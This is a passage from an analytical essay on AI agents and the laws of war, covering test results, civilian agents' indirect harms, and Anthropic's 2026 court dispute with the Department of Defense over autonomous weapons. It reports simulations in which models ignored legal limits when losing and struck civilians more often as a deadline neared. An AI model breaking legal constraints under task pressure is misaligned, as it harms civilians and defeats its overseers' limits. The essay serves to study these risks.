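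The military tests offer only indirect evidence that this happens. Li and colleagues write that models facing unwinnable situations increasingly ignored legal boundaries, but they report no compliance figures for those scenarios. They do report a fall in tactical quality. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 when the two sides were roughly equal and 0.76 when one was more than three times stronger. That score covers targets, resources, timing and the survival of friendly troops, so it does not measure whether the plans became less lawful.

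In Drinkall's simulations, strikes on civilians became much more common towards the end. The models were told which of the 14 days it was, so they may have been trying to win before time ran out. They may also have been retaliating, or continuing a pattern of violence that filled more and more of the history they read. Chupilkin's finding that the chance of success usually mattered more than civilian casualties is also compatible with task pressure, though a human leader might weigh a war the same way.

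Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving a model the same hospital and the same military target many times, changing only how much depended on success or how many lawful alternatives remained. If violations rose as the alternatives disappeared, task pressure would be the likely cause. The electricity company could run a similar test by varying how many disconnections its agent had to complete by the end of the day.

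### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Most general agents handle text about people and never see them, so better cameras won't help. An agent has no information about a patient whom nobody has entered in the records. But it can often ask. A drone that has lost its radio link must decide alone, while an agent that is unsure about a household can write to the customer and wait a week for the answer.

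Agents also tend to cause harm indirectly. When a weapon hits someone, lawyers can ask whether that person was a lawful target. An agent told to cut costs, by contrast, might cancel a maintenance contract, after which a lift fails and traps a man in a wheelchair who appears nowhere in the agent's files. To protect people like him, the agent has to predict the consequences of its actions, which is more like estimating incidental harm in an attack than telling a soldier from a civilian.

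Civilian life has no equivalent of uniforms, white flags or raised hands, but institutions can create signals. A company that uses an AI agent to collect debts could keep a register of customers with medical equipment, which would work like a red cross on a roof. But a customer who falsely claims to have a ventilator risks very little, whereas a fighter who puts down his rifle to fake a surrender risks his life. If the agent believes everyone, the company will collect few debts, but if the agent demands proof, some real patients will fail to provide it in time.

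A general AI agent doing office work has an easier problem than an autonomous weapon in one respect, because it has no lawful human targets. Its developer can tell it to treat everyone as protected, so it only has to recognise what will harm them.

The rule of doubt also assumes that holding fire is safer for the person whose status is in doubt. The same assumption holds when an agent is deciding whether to disconnect a household, but not when it is sending repair crews out after a storm, because any street it leaves until last may have someone on a ventilator. A cautious default doesn't help the agent choose the order, so it needs a way to rank needs.

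### Anthropic's judgement of its own model

In 2026 a dispute over whether a language model was fit to control weapons reached the American courts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic remove these limits and accept "all lawful uses".

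Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). His main reason on weapons was that current models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He added that such weapons could not match the judgement of professional troops without proper oversight, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. The objection was not permanent, as the statement accepts that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence. It also says Anthropic had offered to help make the models more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

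According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Amodei had told officials in January that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Apart from reliability, the company also argued that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

The government's answer was mostly about who should decide. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's capabilities, but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. After the refusal, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude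 Supply Label* (2026) reports that officials argued in a memorandum that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards and might disable the software. AFPI, a policy group that backed the government in court, objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

That objection has some force, since elected governments answer for wars and companies do not. It would be stronger if Anthropic could interrupt a military operation. The California court found that the company had no access to Claude once the military deployed it, could not see how the department used it, and could enforce the limits only as contract terms. A department that disliked the terms could buy from someone else.

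The courts have disagreed about the designations, partly because they applied different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet one procurement law's definition of a supply chain risk. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, two to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition. The majority held that this definition covers a supplier who restricts what a product can do, whatever the motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant intentional subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court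 would probably do so.

Neither ruling depended on whether Claude can tell a civilian from a combatant. Amodei's statement gives no error rate and names no test that would change the company's position, so outsiders cannot check its claim. The claim is reasonably consistent with the WARBENCH results, in which Claude Opus 4.6 did best of nine models but still violated about one in twelve legal constraints. However, that test involved written plans, and Anthropic supplied the military with specially adapted models.

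A developer knows more than anyone else about how its model fails, but it usually has an interest in claiming too much. Anthropic had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, so its admission of unreliability is more credible than a claim of reliability would have been, although a reputation for caution may also have commercial value. Anthropic compared its model with professional troops, a high standard that is closer to the conscientious soldier than to the exhausted recruits in Heller's examples. A model could fall short of that standard and still make fewer mistakes than many real soldiers.

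The refusal gives civilians only limited protection. It does not cover intelligence analysis or operational planning. The military was already using Claude for both, and people may approve a model's bad advice without checking it. The refusal also does not stop the department from putting another company's model, even a less reliable one, into a weapon.

Any judgement about reliability also goes out of date. The appeals court's majority pointed out that Anthropic changes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber". The judges meant this as a reason to distrust the supplier, but it also means that an error rate measured on one version may be wrong for the next. An army or a company that relied on that rate would have to repeat the tests with every update.
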